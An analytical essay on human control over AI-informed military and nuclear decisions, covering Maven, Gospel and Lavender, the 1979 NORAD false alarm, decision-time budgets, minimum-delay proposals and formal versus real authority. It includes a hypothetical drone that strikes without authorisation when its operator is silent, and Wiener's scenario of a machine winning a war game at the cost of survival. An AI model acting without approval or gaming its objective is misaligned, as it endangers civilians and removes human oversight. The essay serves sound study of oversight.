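# Who keeps the last say over consequential actions when AI informs the decision

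## What it means to have the last say over an action

The last say over an action is the power to decide whether it happens, including the power to start it, change it, or stop it before it takes effect. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it harder to tell who holds that power. Software now processes sensor data, identifies targets and recommends responses faster than people can check the results, while the governments that use it and the companies that sell it maintain that a human still decides. Most of the debate concerns weapons, but the same question arises wherever a machine recommends an action and a person approves it, as when a bank's software flags an account for freezing.

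A prominent current case is the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine data from many sources and prepare decisions about targets. Its main contractor is Palantir, an American data company. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons in its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could have managed before they had it. What people contribute to such a strike depends on their place in the process, which an invented case can illustrate.

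### One strike, from sensor to impact

Suppose a surveillance drone films a long vehicle under camouflage netting beside a country road, and the vehicle may be a missile launcher. Once a commander had validated it, the vehicle would fit what the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* calls a time-sensitive target, one that requires an immediate response because it is a fleeting opportunity or a danger to friendly forces. A launcher is both, since it can fire and it can drive away. US doctrine divides the pursuit of such targets into steps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) list find, fix, track, target and engage, and the U.S. Army's targeting manual adds "assess" at the end. The whole sequence is usually called the kill chain. To examine who has the last say, it helps to divide the chain by what each stage produces: sensor data, an analysis, a recommendation, an approval, an order in transit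 and a physical act.

Someone sent the drone to that valley, and someone can turn it round for a second pass. Software then compares the footage with stored images, perhaps matches it with an intercepted radio signal, and marks the vehicle as a probable launcher. An analyst can reject the match or ask for a view from another angle. The recommendation then ranks the vehicle on a list and pairs it with a weapon. Staff can move the vehicle down the list, pick a smaller bomb, or propose waiting until it has left the village.

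Before a person makes the decision, the software has already determined much of what they will see. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, points out in an essay for the Modern War Institute that an operator may respond differently to a 95 percent probability that the target is hostile than to a 5 percent probability that it is not, although the two figures are equivalent.

An officer with authority over strikes now approves or rejects the strike. In the Israeli army's process, as Vision of Humanity describes it, two AI systems supplied the reports, the Gospel for buildings and infrastructure and Lavender for people. Analysts judged whether each object qualified as a target, and a higher-ranking intelligence officer could then confirm the strike.

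After someone approves a target, the approval still has to reach a weapon. When people relay it by voice or retype the coordinates, each of them has a chance to question it, but software can remove those chances. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports for the defence publisher Janes that parts of Palantir's platform can run with a human operator approving the target and the system connecting the sensor to the "effector", the industry's term for whatever carries out the strike. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet.

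Then someone or something fires. A pilot who arrives and sees children around the vehicle can hold fire, and at that moment the pilot has the last say, whatever the officer approved. How long the moment lasts depends on the weapon. Hong (2004) recounts in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that a president who sent nuclear bombers had two or three hours before they reached the point of no return. The intercontinental missiles that gradually replaced them left a few minutes for the decision, and nobody could call a missile back. The choice of weapon, often made years earlier by other people, had changed the last point at which anyone could stop an attack.

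### The right to refuse and the ability to refuse

The officer who approves the strike on the launcher has a formal say, which is the recognised right to approve, refuse or stop an action. An effective say is the ability to change whether and how the action happens, and it requires time, information and means as well as the right.

A person can easily have the right to refuse an action without having an effective say over it. Suppose an officer has fifteen seconds to decide on a recommended missile strike on a vehicle, shown as a pin on a map, a score and one still picture. The officer may refuse, and nobody would contest the refusal. But the officer cannot see the original footage, does not know that an analyst had doubts about the netting, and has other recommendations waiting. If the vehicle were a hay lorry, the officer would very likely still approve the strike. A fair rough test of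 an effective say is whether the person would have had a reasonable chance of finding out that a recommendation was wrong and acting on it. Acting on it also requires the technical means. An officer who learns of the mistake a minute after approval, with the missile still in flight, has the right and the information to stop it, but cannot do so if jamming has cut the link to the missile.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It argues that a formal place in the process is not enough, and that the person must be able to understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, step in when something goes wrong, and answer for the outcome. Only the last of these is mainly a matter of rules. An officer whom the army has made responsible for a decision may still be unable to understand a score in fifteen seconds.

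Someone can also have an effective say without a recognised right to it. A technician can stop the strike by unplugging the server, and a pilot can stop it by falsely reporting that cloud hid the vehicle. An effective say comes in degrees and varies with workload. An officer may have it over one strike in an hour but lose it when there are forty.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military AI usually describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts after activation and no one can intervene in time. The difference between "in" and "on" is what happens when the person does nothing. If an officer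 does not respond to a planned strike on a launcher, the strike goes ahead when the officer is on the loop but not when the officer is in it.

Trabucco's essay opens with an imagined case that shows how a designer can blur who has the last say. An AI-enabled drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place, predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and asks its operators to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone, having received no answer, attacks and kills six noncombatants. Because the drone treated silence as consent, the operator was at most on the loop, although the request for authorisation suggested a human in the loop. With only fifteen seconds to weigh the strike, the operator was perhaps not even on the loop.

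A decision-support system is software that analyses, ranks or recommends and leaves the action to a person. Maven is one, as US officials describe it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Whether a person must approve each action or can only step in to stop it does not determine how much effective say that person has. Someone who watches an autonomous weapon circle for twenty minutes, with a working abort button and a clear view of the situation, may be better able to prevent a mistake than someone who must approve a recommendation in five seconds. When Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Their six scenarios did not vary how much effective say a person had, only how lethal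 the use was and how much of it the machine handled.

"Deployment" is also ambiguous. It can mean sending force, or some other consequential measure, into action, as when a missile goes to the launcher or a bank freezes an account. It can also mean putting an AI system into a role, as when a headquarters installs target-ranking software. Suppose that in March a minister approves the installation of an autonomous air-defence battery, and the battery fires in June. A human decided to deploy the system, but nobody decided in June to deploy force. An assurance that "humans decide on deployment" could therefore be true of installing the system without covering the use of force.

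### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

The worry that speed could make human control meaningless is older than any of these systems. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In a December 1959 lecture, published in *Science* the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he disputed the assumption that people can always correct a machine because nothing comes out of it that they have not put in. His counterexample was an IBM checkers program that learned from its record. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

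Wiener's central argument, however, depends on machines being fast rather than clever. He granted that people may in principle come to understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but said they might not do so in the time the machine takes to act. Their criticism of the machine may then be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". People can therefore have a working means of stopping a machine and still use it too late, as a driver can brake too late to avoid a wall.

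Wiener went on to separate the power to intervene from the knowledge of when to use it, which is essentially the difference between a formal and an effective say. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because no signals come back about the body's position. Similarly, an operator with an off-switch may not know when to press it until it is too late. The owner of an automated bottle factory, for example, may go bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

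Wiener's gravest example was a machine that learns to push the nuclear button. It could not train on real nuclear wars, so it would have to train on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

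Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints passages in which he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argues that any intentions it seems to show are ones the programmer specified in advance, or follow from those by rules the programmer also specified. Newspapers of the day presented this as an expert's reassurance, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces some of them. In draft comments from March 1981, Samuel (1981) held to his view, calling Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complaining that those who shared them blamed the computer for human failings.

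Samuel's point is a good reply to talk of machines dominating their masters, but it doesn't answer Wiener's argument from speed. A car has no will, and everything it does follows from its design and the driver's inputs, yet it can still hit a wall before the driver can stop it. Samuel's point can even strengthen Wiener's, because if all the machine's intentions were set before it started, people may be able to correct them only before it starts.

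### Four answers today

US military leaders hold that, in principle, AI advises and people decide. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, commanders distinguish AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it, and they say humans make the final decisions on strikes. On this view, the software changes how quickly and how well an officer is informed, but the same people keep authority and responsibility. This may well be accurate as a description of formal say. To answer Wiener, it must also be true of effective say, which means that an officer who can refuse a strike must be in a position to know when to refuse.

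Critics reply that approval is turning into a formality. Jungherr and colleagues, who draw on earlier work by Cummings and Johnson, warn that time pressure and complexity may make human oversight of military AI more formal than meaningful. Another cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. On time pressure, critics can cite Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, who, Al-Monitor (2026) reports, promotes systems that compress a kill chain from hours to seconds because they make an adversary obsolete. A person who approves one step in that chain would have only part of those seconds to decide. A defender of the present arrangement can answer that the machine may shorten the searching and sorting without reducing the officer's time to decide. Whether it does has to be checked for each system.

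Others think people should keep control by setting limits in advance and letting machines act within them, rather than by approving each act. Trabucco argues that requiring positive human authorisation for every engagement would throw away the advantage of an autonomous weapon. Trabucco focuses instead on earlier choices, such as how developers bound the system's behaviour and whether a campaign planner sends it into a city or keeps it to the open sea and the desert. Trabucco does not claim that these choices add up to meaningful human control, the proposed and much disputed standard that people must have real and not nominal control over the use of force. Wiener similarly advised getting the purpose right beforehand. The difficulty is foreseeing what could go wrong within the limits. In the drone story, a planner had authorised strikes in remote areas and the vehicle was in a remote area,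 so the strike that killed six noncombatants was within the planner's limits.

The broadest answer concerns people as a whole, who may lose the means to act even if no one takes a decision away from them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) traces versions of this answer to two earlier works. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) described economies, cultures and states drifting away from human preferences, driven by their own incentives. Bales (2024) distinguished AI systems that dominate people from those that incapacitate them or take over the key role in deciding humanity's future. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, through a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. People can lose that ability without any machine gaining it. An army might still require an officer's approval for every strike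 but forget how to find a launcher without the software, so that refusing to rely on the software would mean finding no launchers at all. Control in this sense also depends on which person or group is considered, and on the level of their goals. A general whose headquarters now strikes ten times as many targets may have gained control over the campaign while the officers who approve the strikes have lost control over each one.

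## How much time AI leaves a person to decide

Software that takes over searching and sorting may give an officer more time to decide on each strike, or less if it also increases the number of strikes. The outcome depends on what else has to happen between the event and the last useful moment to act.

### A time budget

The time a person has to decide is whatever the other steps leave over:

time to decide = time until action must be taken − (detection + analysis + verification + consultation + transmission)

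Detection is the delay before any sensor picks up the event. Analysis turns the signal into a claim, such as that forty missiles are heading for Montana. Verification checks the claim against something other than the analysis that produced it. Consultation brings in the people the decider has to hear from, and transmission carries the order to whoever will act on it. The steps can overlap. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, observe that the functions of nuclear command blur together in a crisis as people work under time pressure. If staff check a warning while senior officers are still joining the call, those minutes count only once toward the total time used.

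AI mainly shortens analysis. It also lengthens verification, because somebody has to find out whether the machine is right. And the deadline itself may move, if an organisation or an opponent responds to faster analysis by expecting faster action. The change in the decider's time is therefore:

gain = analysis time saved − verification time added − time by which the deadline moves forward

A missile attack shows how the terms trade off. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, puts the flight of a Soviet intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes. Satellites detect a launch within minutes of liftoff, according to Cortino and Murphy, and ground radars then track the missile. Suppose the president wants the option to launch US land-based missiles before the warheads arrive, and that crews must act by minute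 25 to do so. The other figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Minutes | Crews must act by | Detection | Analysis | Verification | Consultation | Transmission | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 25 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| With AI, quick checks | 25 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| With AI, slow checks | 25 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| With AI, quick checks, earlier deadline | 20 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

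The software saves five minutes of analysis in every case that uses it. The president gains three minutes if checking its output takes two minutes more than before, and loses two if checking takes seven minutes more. In the bottom row, planners know that warnings now come sooner, so they want a safety margin and tell crews to be ready to launch by minute 20. The president then has less time than without the software, even though it works perfectly.

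A president would realistically have on the order of six minutes to decide on a nuclear response. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the memoir of Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, who put the time at three to seven minutes during the Carter administration. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* puts it at tens of minutes at best and possibly far less.

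Time can also run out before the president has a chance to decide. A 1960s radar system gave three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines off the North American coast, according to the National Security Archive. By the table's figures, consultation and transmission alone would take eight minutes, so someone would have to skip a step or have decided on the response beforehand.

### Whether faster warning buys leaders time

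In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish two reasons a person may have too little time to decide. Inherent scarcity comes from the situation itself, such as a missile's flight time. Scarcity is induced when an organisation demands that people keep pace with the machine. Supporters of AI in nuclear warning are trying to relieve inherent scarcity.

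General Anthony Cotton, while head of US Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, said that AI could give leaders more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI to combine data from many sensors, helping operators confirm real threats faster, tell warheads from decoys and chase fewer false alarms. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that having longer to decide also gives leaders more time to de-escalate.

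There is a precedent for technology giving people more time to decide. In the early 1960s, US early-warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice of an attack. The infrared satellites that followed gave 25 to 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive, because they detected the missiles' exhaust soon after launch, while the radars could detect missiles only once they came over the horizon.

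AI might also give leaders more time by detecting signs of a possible attack earlier. Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, told an audience that it can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them, which gives intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. If software notices unusual activity at a missile base two days before a launch, leaders gain far more time than faster processing could save during the missile's flight. But unusual activity at a base is much weaker evidence of an attack than a missile in the air.

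Amoroso and colleagues agree that extra minutes would be valuable, but they doubt that faster processing would provide them. An officer cannot tell from a system's overall accuracy whether the current alarm is one of its rare mistakes. Machine-learning systems also make errors that a person looking at the same scene would avoid, as researchers have shown by constructing inputs that fool them. Because much of the processing is opaque, finding out why the system raised an alarm takes time. Given the consequences of a mistaken nuclear launch, someone has to investigate every alarm, which may take as much time as the system saved, or more.

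The old warning system's workload shows how even a highly accurate machine could raise false alarms. Hart and Goldwater count 1,544 routine conferences in 1979, at which duty officers dealt with sensor readings and equipment changes, and 78 more to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. A machine that judged such events correctly 99.9 percent of the time would have got one or two of the 1,622 wrong that year. Because no attack took place, each mistake would have been a false alarm.

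But the argument from checking shows only a possibility, because Amoroso and colleagues do not measure how long checking takes. Their argument is strongest if checking means reconstructing the machine's reasons, but an officer can also check a warning against a different sensor. The American system was designed to rely on this. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while radars track the missile as a solid object, so a fault or unusual natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. A real emergency showed how quickly such a check can work.

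### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. that day, screens at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack, as Forden recounts in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The posts were the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's reserve command centre in Maryland. The attack was a simulation meant for testing that had got into NORAD's live warning computer, which passed it on automatically, as designed.

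Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what happened next in a memo to President Carter, included in a White House file by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Within sixty seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that the warning data conflicted. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and detected nothing, and the satellites showed no matching launches. At about the same time, the officer in charge at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, the middle of three levels of alarm. Less than six minutes after the first alert, its members had concluded that the attack was spurious. They never called a missile attack conference, the highest level, which would have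 brought in the president. Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* counts eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

The first useful verification took under a minute, and reaching a shared conclusion took about five more. That would have left a president a fair amount of time if the missiles had been coming from Soviet territory. But the display showed missiles from submarines, and if the submarines had been close to the coast, six minutes would have been most or all of the warning time.

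While the officers conferred, at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered nuclear forces to a higher alert. But *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went onto heightened alert, and Forden writes that the underground launch centres received a preliminary warning. If Wright is correct, preparations for a nuclear response had begun before the checking was finished.

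Gates wrote that William Odom, an aide, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a call at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The calls probably came on 3 June 1980, the date Kimball (2019) gives, when a faulty chip caused a false alarm. The National Security Archive places them on 9 November 1979, and they have become the best-known story about the false alarm that day. The hour fits June much better, since Hart and Goldwater have that alarm beginning at 2:26 a.m. On either date, Brzezinski chose to wait for confirmation, which used up minutes the president would have needed to decide.

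An incident five weeks before the November alarm shows what happens when a warning is not confirmed. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo of 3 October, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that a West Coast radar had reported, with high confidence, that a submarine-launched missile was about to land off Oregon. Odom described hearing this on the telephone and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer did not raise the alarm further because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom noted that the switchboard could have put the president on the line instantly, but with "only the uncertain data on which no confident decision could have been made".

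The November alarm reassured Brown, who praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". That is a fair description of what the officers did, but they were also lucky. Wright points out that the radars were working and relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, though the invasion of Afghanistan ended that calm within months. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that a Soviet missile test at the same hour could have made the outcome more dangerous. The Pentagon's investigators fixed the particular fault. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), NORAD moved software testing to a separate building. Seven months after the November alarm, the chip failed, and Strategic Air Command then changed its own procedure. Its duty officer had been told to alert the bomber crews at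 any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to use some of the little time available to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' first.

The officers of 1979 could check quickly because data from some sensors reached them directly, without passing through the computer that was wrong. This matters more to the disagreement between Cotton and Amoroso and colleagues than any accuracy figure does. If AI merges satellite and radar data into one assessment, a person may be able to test it in a minute, provided the command posts still receive the separate readings. Without those readings, the person has nothing to compare the assessment with and has to investigate the machine to check it. Presenters at a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) worried more about AI outputs meant to support a rapid decision, which people cannot validate, than about outputs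 that people have time to validate.

The deadline depends on how the United States plans to fight as well as on the missile's flight time. A president has to decide before the warheads land only if the plan is to launch missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy. Wright argues for giving up that option. He calculates that if Russia destroyed all 450 US land-based missiles in their silos, the United States would still have about 1,050 warheads on submarines, and it could retaliate with them after establishing what had happened. Defenders of the option reply that Russia must believe the land-based missiles could escape a surprise attack, and that a president should have every choice available. Whatever its merits as strategy, Wright's proposal would give a president more time than any improvement in software, because it would remove the deadline.

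### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli analysts who reviewed targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 were not working against the flight time of a missile. Public knowledge of their working conditions comes largely from two investigations that *+972 Magazine* and its partner *Local Call* published in 2023 and 2024, based on unnamed Israeli intelligence sources. Amoroso and colleagues use the reported conditions as their main example of induced scarcity.

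According to the investigations, automation raised the production of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, had given the same numbers in an interview before the war. The claims about human review, however, come from unnamed sources. One compared the work to a factory, with no time to look deeply into a target, and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another said that people often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, the system that marked individuals, and reported personally spending about 20 seconds on each one before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The sources also reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to a militant group or none.

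The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement to the *Guardian* in April 2024, it denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently, under international law and its own directives. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, repeats the allegations about Lavender but takes them from the same two magazines, so it adds no independent confirmation. The military's requirement that analysts examine each target does not contradict the allegation about time, because an examination could last 20 seconds or half an hour.

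The rate of 100 targets a day is associated with Gospel, which proposed buildings and other structures, and the 20 seconds with Lavender. Combining the two figures therefore gives an illustration, not a description of any one unit's day.

| Time per review | Time for 100 reviews | Eight-hour shifts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 33 minutes | less than 1 |
| 5 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | just over 1 |
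| 30 minutes | 50 hours | just over 6 |

If ten of every hundred recommendations are wrong, checking only whether the target is male will catch the mistakes that involve women and no others. Spending half an hour on each recommendation might catch many more, and seven analysts, a small number for an army, could review all hundred in a normal working day. If the allegations are true, the reviewers were short of time because of how commanders staffed the work and what they rewarded, both of which an order could have changed.

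The machine saved a lot of analysis time, but commanders moved the deadline up by more than the time saved, which left reviewers less time to decide. Reviewers kept the same formal authority, but one who spent half an hour on a single name would have fallen ninety names behind a colleague working at the alleged pace of 20 seconds per name.

The article in The Cipher Brief suggests a more fundamental problem than commanders' demands. It argues that there is little point in using the machine if the reviewer redoes its work, and little point in having the reviewer otherwise. This dilemma is too simple, because finding one suspicious name among a million phone records is a different task from examining the evidence against that name, and a machine can do the finding without making the examination redundant. The article itself concedes that people catch obvious errors of a kind that machines are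 bad at recognising. It argues more convincingly that during an operation nobody can verify a machine's reasoning across all the data it processed. Experiments can test how well reviewers do with the time they get.

Time pressure can also come from an opponent, and then neither "inherent" nor "induced" fits well. The same article cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. A company whose staff take three days to approve a repair did not choose this deadline, so for the company the scarcity of time might as well be inherent. For attackers and defenders as a group, the scarcity is induced, because each side has to keep pace with the other.

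### Five seconds

If machines move too quickly for people to have time to decide, an obvious remedy is to make the machines wait, and financial markets have tried this. On 6 May 2010, in the Flash Crash, US share prices fell steeply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the sequence in a joint report that September. A large automated sell order had hit an unsettled market in futures on the S&P 500 share index, and fast trading programs began passing contracts among themselves while buyers disappeared. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

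One recovery after one halt cannot prove that the halt caused it, but it is plausible given the regulators' account that selling pressure eased and buyers came back during the pause. Trading in many individual shares kept deteriorating for some minutes after the futures had turned. It is hard to see the episode as people regaining the chance to decide, because no person ordered the halt and hardly anyone could have thought through the state of the market in five seconds. To the extent the pause worked, it did so by interrupting a chain of automatic reactions and letting other orders arrive.

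In 2026 Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst, proposed the same five seconds for war, to allow for human judgement. Her proposal, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement that the recommendation authorises. The minimum would apply by default to decisions about people and about platforms such as vehicles and ships. Systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells would be exempt because they have too little time to wait, and commanders could waive the minimum when operations required it. Military services could also set longer minimums where there were many civilians or the target was ambiguous.

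Viteznik takes the number from three kinds of evidence. In studies of people taking back control from an automated car, drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the situation, and understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. Research on telling friend from foe in combat found that delays of about ten seconds in position updates made identification markedly worse, which Viteznik interprets as an upper limit on useful waiting. The third is a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which the operator of a US Patriot air-defence battery had under ten seconds before the battery shot down an allied Tornado jet.

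The driving studies are good evidence that two seconds is too short, but weak evidence that five is enough. A driver who looks up at the road needs to grasp where the other cars are, while an officer may need to know whether a man on a list is a militant, which looking longer at the screen will not reveal. The combat research concerns stale information, which is not a problem for an officer who thinks for ten seconds while the display keeps updating. In the Tornado case, the operator had perhaps twice the proposed minimum and still did not stop the engagement. Viteznik acknowledges that five seconds would not necessarily have prevented it and presents the number as a minimum that other rules can build on.

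Five seconds is short even as a minimum delay. The alleged practice with Lavender, at about 20 seconds a name, would take four times as long as the rule requires. An officer could review a hundred recommendations in 8 minutes and 20 seconds and still comply. The rule as Viteznik states it also does not limit how many recommendations may arrive at once. If forty arrive together, all forty delays can run out during the same five seconds, while the officer is still reading the first recommendation.

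The main military objection is that an opponent will not wait. Viteznik grants that a five-second minimum will be a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed, but answers that US forces already operate with delays from slow data links, and that air-defence systems such as Aegis leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene. The article in The Cipher Brief makes the objection more forcefully, arguing that a side that lets the machine complete the whole cycle operates orders of magnitude faster than one that keeps a person at the point of decision, and that the review step may lose the slower side the fight. An army that pauses alone could lose by waiting, unlike traders during a trading halt, which applies to all of them.

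How much this matters depends on the deadline. A five-second delay may decide the outcome when defending against a salvo of missiles or an attack on a computer network, but even half an hour would make no difference to a strike on a building that analysts have watched for a week. The mobile launcher on the country road falls in between, since it might drive off in ten minutes, but hardly in five seconds. So the objection is serious mainly in the cases that the proposal already exempts or lets commanders waive. Slower cases leave room for a much longer minimum delay. The danger there is the one alleged in Gaza, where the commanders who would be able to waive the rule are also the people demanding more targets. Limiting how many recommendations one person may approve in a shift would address that danger more directly than a minimum delay. At half an hour each, the limit for an eight-hour shift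 would be sixteen.

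## What human approval adds when a machine recommends

Half an hour for each target helps only if the officer can use it to learn something the machine's recommendation leaves out. An officer who learns nothing will approve what the software proposed after a delay. Economists described the same problem between managers and their subordinates long before Maven existed.

### How an adviser comes to decide

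Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a superior who has the right to decide and a subordinate who makes proposals. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority", which is almost the same as the distinction between a formal and an effective say.

In the model, several projects look alike at the start, and at least one would be a disaster. Both people investigate, and the superior has probability E of learning what every project would yield, while the subordinate has probability e. A superior who knows the yields picks the project they prefer, whatever the subordinate proposed. A superior who does not know them would risk the disaster by choosing alone, and so does better to accept the proposal of a subordinate who does. If neither knows, no project goes ahead. The probability that the subordinate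 in effect decides is therefore (1 − E)e. The table gives the results for an adviser who knows the yields 95 percent of the time (e = 0.95).

| | E = 0.9 | E = 0.5 | E = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior decides | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Adviser in effect decides | 9.5% | 47.5% | 85.5% |
| Neither knows, so nothing happens | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

The superior has the same right to overrule the adviser in every column, but knows enough to use that right nine times as often in the first column as in the last.

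In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who approves proposals without understanding them is behaving sensibly, which makes the problem harder to cure than laziness would be. The superior's favourite project yields a profit B, and the superior can expect a fraction α of B from the subordinate's favourite, so α measures how well their aims agree. E and e are the probabilities that the superior and the subordinate, respectively, learn the projects' payoffs. Before the cost of investigating, the superior expects EB + (1 − E)eαB, so each unit of E is worth (1 − αe)B. When e is 0.95, this is 0.525B if α is 0.5, but less than 0.1B if α is 0.95. The superior therefore gains less from checking proposals as the adviser becomes more capable and its proposals come closer to what the superior wants, which would give an officer with a very good targeting system a rational motive to stop checking its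 recommendations.

Two extensions of the model fit a busy headquarters. If a superior has many subordinates, attending to one makes it harder to attend to the others, so E falls for each. If a project loses value while the superior investigates, the superior stops investigating sooner, and doesn't start at all if they trust the subordinate enough. Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in this reduced scrutiny, because subordinates work harder when their superiors seldom overrule them. That argument doesn't apply to software, which runs the same way however often officers overrule it, but it may still apply to the analysts who supply the software's data.

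A footnote in the paper describes how a superior who knows nothing can still block a seriously harmful project. If the superior can verify evidence once someone produces it, they can withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. Similarly, an officer who cannot assess a target could refuse every strike that arrives without proof, such as a recent photograph, that the building is not a school. This takes much less knowledge than choosing targets.

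The model assumes an adviser that either knows the answer or knows that it doesn't, so it leaves out an important problem with machines, which is that software can be confidently wrong. Experiments can measure how often people notice these errors.

### Catching mistakes and spoiling good advice

A reviewer can correct a machine's mistakes, but can also reject recommendations that were right. If the machine is right in a fraction a of cases, and the reviewer corrects a fraction c of its mistakes and spoils a fraction s of its right answers, then:

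change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − as

If a machine is right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its mistakes adds 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, but loses that gain by wrongly overturning about one in 38 of its right answers. So even a fairly careful person can make a good machine's results worse. However, this calculation counts all mistakes equally, and in war some are much worse than others. Wrongly refusing a strike on a launcher may let it escape, but wrongly approving a strike may kill a family, so giving a person the power to refuse can be worthwhile even if it lowers overall accuracy.

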